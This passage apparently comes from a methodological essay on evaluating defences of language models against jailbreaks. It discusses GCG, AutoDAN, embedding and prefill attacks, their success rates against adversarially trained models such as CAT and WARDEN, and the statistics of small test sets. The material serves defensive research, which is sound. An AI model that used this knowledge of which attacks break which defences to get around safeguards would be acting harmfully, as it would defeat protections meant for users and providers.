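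Small errors can also make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is. In 94% of 3,000 GCG runs, the toolbox's checks caught token sequences that no typed text could produce and that existing software had let through. Fixing this and other details of tokenization raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. A toolbox can make sure that an attack works, but researchers still have to choose the right attack for the defence.

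Other work tries to avoid slow attacks. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, measured how well three fast tests predicted the combined result of six text attacks. They ran the six attacks on 33 models and 300 harmful requests, with 727 candidate prompts per request. The fast tests were the plain request, a prefilled opening for the answer, and an embedding attack. The six attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end GPU, the embedding attack took about 5 seconds, and the other two tests took about one second.

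Asking the harmful question directly came closest to the full set of attacks in ranking models from different families. Its rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two methods. It needed at least 50 requests to do this well, because robust models rarely answer a plain harmful request and a small sample often finds a rate of exactly zero for models that differ in robustness.

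A good ranking across a group of models doesn't rule out masking in any one of them, because one model with misleading gradients could sit far off the trend without changing the correlation much. For a model trained on embedding attacks, a short embedding attack also comes close to reusing the training attack. The plain request avoids that problem because it involves no gradients. Beyer and colleagues did include CAT models and followed one CAPO training run. All three fast tests tracked the full set closely in that run, but it had only four checkpoints.

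New defences still often get a much smaller test. For example, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* tests its method, WARDEN, on 40 HarmBench requests with four attacks: the plain request, handwritten jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The number of requests is small because, according to the paper, attacks that optimise a prompt take a lot of computation.

None of the four attacks is an embedding attack, so the evaluation can't show whether the inner attack was strong enough. None rewords the request either, though rewording broke CAT most often. The paper's main measure averages the four success rates, which can hide a weakness. For example, retrained CAT on Llama 2 averages 10.63%, but GCG succeeds 32.5% of the time. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

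Results can also vary between training runs of the same defence. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests against a released CAT version of Llama 3, and on 22.5% against a version retrained for the WARDEN paper. Over the four attacks, the average success rates were 1.25% for the released model and 6.25% for the retrained one. Adding one form of WARDEN lowered the retrained model's average to 4.5%, a much smaller change than the difference between the two CAT models. Several training runs of each method would show whether WARDEN caused the improvement.

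### What zero out of 40 means

WARDEN's results contain many zeros. If an attack's true success rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of no success in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 40 the limit is 7.2%. (The earlier figure of almost 9% for the same result comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which is slightly more cautious.) An attack that works on one request in fourteen could therefore still score zero. With 300 requests the limit falls to 1.0%. The limit is approximately 3/n.

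Running four attacks on the same 40 requests doesn't provide 160 independent observations, because if one attack fails on a request, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Comparing two defences takes more data than bounding the attack success rate of one. A tester would need about 900 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% success rate from a 2.5% one with an ordinary test at the 5% significance level. Testing both models on the same requests and comparing the results request by request would reduce that number.

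Testing with more requests gives a more precise estimate of a particular attack's success rate, but it doesn't show how the defence would perform against a stronger attack. Even if the ten-step training attack failed on all 10,000 requests, the model could still be at a degenerate minimum.

### Is a limited test ever enough?

The GPU time needed is a serious argument for testing less. For each model, the six attacks that Beyer and colleagues ran would take about 19 hours on 40 requests and six days on 300. A researcher comparing dozens of training settings can't do that for each one, so fast tests are a sensible way to choose which models to test fully.

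A second argument is that most attackers can't do what the strongest tests do. Users of a chat service can only type text, the provider may limit how often they try, and few people will spend days on one request. If a service never exposes its embeddings, a successful embedding attack doesn't break it. Carlini and colleagues themselves insist that nobody should call a defence broken because of an attack outside its threat model.

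A threat model should limit what the attacker can change and know, rather than the number of steps in an attack. As Carlini and colleagues point out, hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Limits on effort also protect less than they appear to, because one patient attacker can publish a prompt for others to copy. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, attackers who could only supply text still beat most of the twelve defences.

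Embedding tests are useful even when no attacker could run them, because CAT trains the model against embedding shifts. If the model is still vulnerable to those shifts, its resistance to text attacks must come from something other than the worst-case robustness that the training objective describes. Developers who can't run these tests can still publish a limited result if they claim only what they tested, for example that no attack succeeded in 40 requests under four named attacks.
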